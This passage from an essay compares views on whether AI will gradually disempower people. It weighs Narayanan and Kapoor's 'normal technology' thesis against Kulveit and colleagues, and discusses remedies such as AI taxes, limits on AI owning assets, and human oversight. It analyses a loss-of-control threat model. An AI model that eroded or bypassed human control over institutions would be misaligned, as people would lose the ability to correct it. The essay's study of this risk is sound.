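The main empirical challenge to the forecast comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in a 2025 essay that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Researchers first produce a language model, then a company builds a code editor around it, and individuals use the editor to make simple apps. People and organisations adapt only later to a world in which software can be made to fit one person.

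In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow effects even if AI's abilities kept advancing rapidly. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. Rapid changes in employment or in how organisations work would therefore be evidence against their view, but an impressive new model would not. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, they reported with approval the journalist Derek Thompson's view that growth and unemployment still looked normal.

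The obvious reply is that slow change is what Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a decade of ordinary statistics is consistent with both views.

Slow adoption can still make a large difference, but only if people notice the problem while they can do something about it. Suppose people's influence over some institution falls steadily from 100% to nothing, and that they become alarmed at 60% but can no longer reverse the loss below 40%. If the decline takes 10 years, they have 2 years to act. If it takes 60, they have 12, which is long enough to pass laws and set up new agencies. But if favorable statistics delay the alarm until influence has fallen to 40%, they have no time in either case.

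Governments must also be willing to act. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare for AI's risks by spreading defences across society, an approach they call resilience, but concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. They blame this partly on "sclerosis in the federal government". The sluggishness that delays the adoption of AI would then also delay the response to it.

Their essay also contains a deeper disagreement, about whether people will still be needed. They deny that advanced AI will make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations, and people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. If they are right, a strike by the people who supervise AI could still stop the economy, and institutions would keep a reason to serve those workers.

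As AI improves, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the share of work that goes into supervising it to rise, while Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to cut supervision because it slows them down. A rise over the next few years wouldn't show who is right, since firms might supervise AI closely only until they trusted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to predict what follows the period they describe, comparing themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution who couldn't have foreseen computers. The later stages of gradual disempowerment could come after that period.

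### From wrecked machines to taxes on AI

The remedies differ because the authors disagree about what causes the loss of control. In *Erewhon*, even a harmless machine is dangerous because its descendants might rule people. The Erewhonians therefore destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Mountains isolate their country, so no industrial rival takes advantage. A real country that did the same would face competition from countries that kept their machines, like the competition Butler described among machine owners.

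Winner thought that people no longer understood what their systems did for them or to them, so he proposed that groups agree to disconnect from some technology for a while and study their own discomfort. He called this "epistemological Luddism" and made clear that he wasn't recommending that anyone smash machines. People could then use what they had learned to design something better. A hospital could try this by working without its AI systems for a week, but it would have to do so while its doctors could still manage without them, because a later experiment might kill patients.

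Joy feared technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered organisms and intelligent robots, because after a single accident or malicious act they could spread irreversibly. He wanted scientists to relinquish certain kinds of knowledge, with inspections modelled on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. This remedy is a poor fit for gradual disempowerment, because no particular line of research causes the harm. Governments would have to ban products that are useful and, individually, mostly safe. Kapoor and Narayanan also object to any attempt to contain AI on practical grounds, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and rivals can match the leading systems within months.

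Kulveit and colleagues blame the loss of control on institutions' declining need for people. They suggest that governments could tax AI revenue to support people and to subsidise human participation in important industries. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' freedom to act, own assets or trade. They also suggest giving citizens AI delegates that represent their interests at the speed of the systems they deal with.

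The tax would replace lost wages, as Moravec's would. The subsidy tries to keep people involved in production, but it would restore little of their leverage. Suppose a machine can do a job for £10,000 a year and a person costs £40,000. A subsidy slightly above £30,000 persuades the employer to hire the person, but if she then goes on strike, the employer can install the machine and be hardly any worse off.

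Limits on what AI may do or own address the cause more directly, by keeping people necessary. But they also sacrifice much of the value AI could provide, and the more they sacrifice, the more firms and countries gain by evading them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. AI delegates address a different problem, which is that people are too slow to take part. They could argue a citizen's case quickly and well, but they wouldn't give the other side a reason to care about it.

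For a more lasting remedy, Kulveit and colleagues look to research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values. So far this is a goal with no method for reaching it. They say that nobody, including them, has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Kapoor and Narayanan would object to some of these measures even as stopgaps. They think an intervention is more "extraordinary", and needs stronger justification, the more it restricts activity before any harm appears, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal government. A ban on AI systems owning property would restrict activity before any harm appears. Resilience avoids this problem, but it relies on agencies, courts and companies to defend the public, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, these institutions would gradually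 lose their reason to do so.

### Efficiency and self-reliance

In March 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo returned to an older concern, that people give up autonomy in exchange for efficiency. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and carry out one's plans even when others turn hostile. He argues that economists tend to neglect autonomy because efficiency gains are easy to count and appear quickly, while a loss of autonomy may show only in a crisis. One of his examples is American military supply chains, which came to depend on Chinese production because it was cheaper.

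Ngo's definition shows that the Claude study leaves out the risk that a tool replacing a skill might fail. Sharma and colleagues write that a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has lost a skill without being disempowered. That is reasonable as long as the satellites work. The United States Naval Academy had stopped teaching celestial navigation, but brought it back in 2015 partly because an enemy might attack the satellite system.

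Ngo also thinks that tracking AI progress through economic growth relies too heavily on economics. The same objection applies to using AI's share of output as an indicator of disempowerment, because output reflects ordinary conditions, while political power, in his view, depends on what would happen in the worst case. A government would learn more about its country's dependence on AI by rehearsing a month without it, which is close to Winner's experiment.

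Winner wanted people to judge technologies partly by how much dependence they create, so Ngo's emphasis isn't new. Ngo's explanation of why people miss the loss is more specific, although he says he has no precise theory of it. He also admits that thinkers who reason like economists have forecast AI well, including how widely it would spread and how much investment it would attract. He suggests that their methods may work best while institutions are stable, and less well once AI systems can hold political power.

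A country that relies on itself for everything is usually poorer than one that trades. Ngo mentions the Amish as a group that has been able to live differently by keeping apart from commercial pressure. They have done so inside a much richer and better-armed country that lets them. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to high school. The Amish relied on the court because they could not have resisted the state by themselves.
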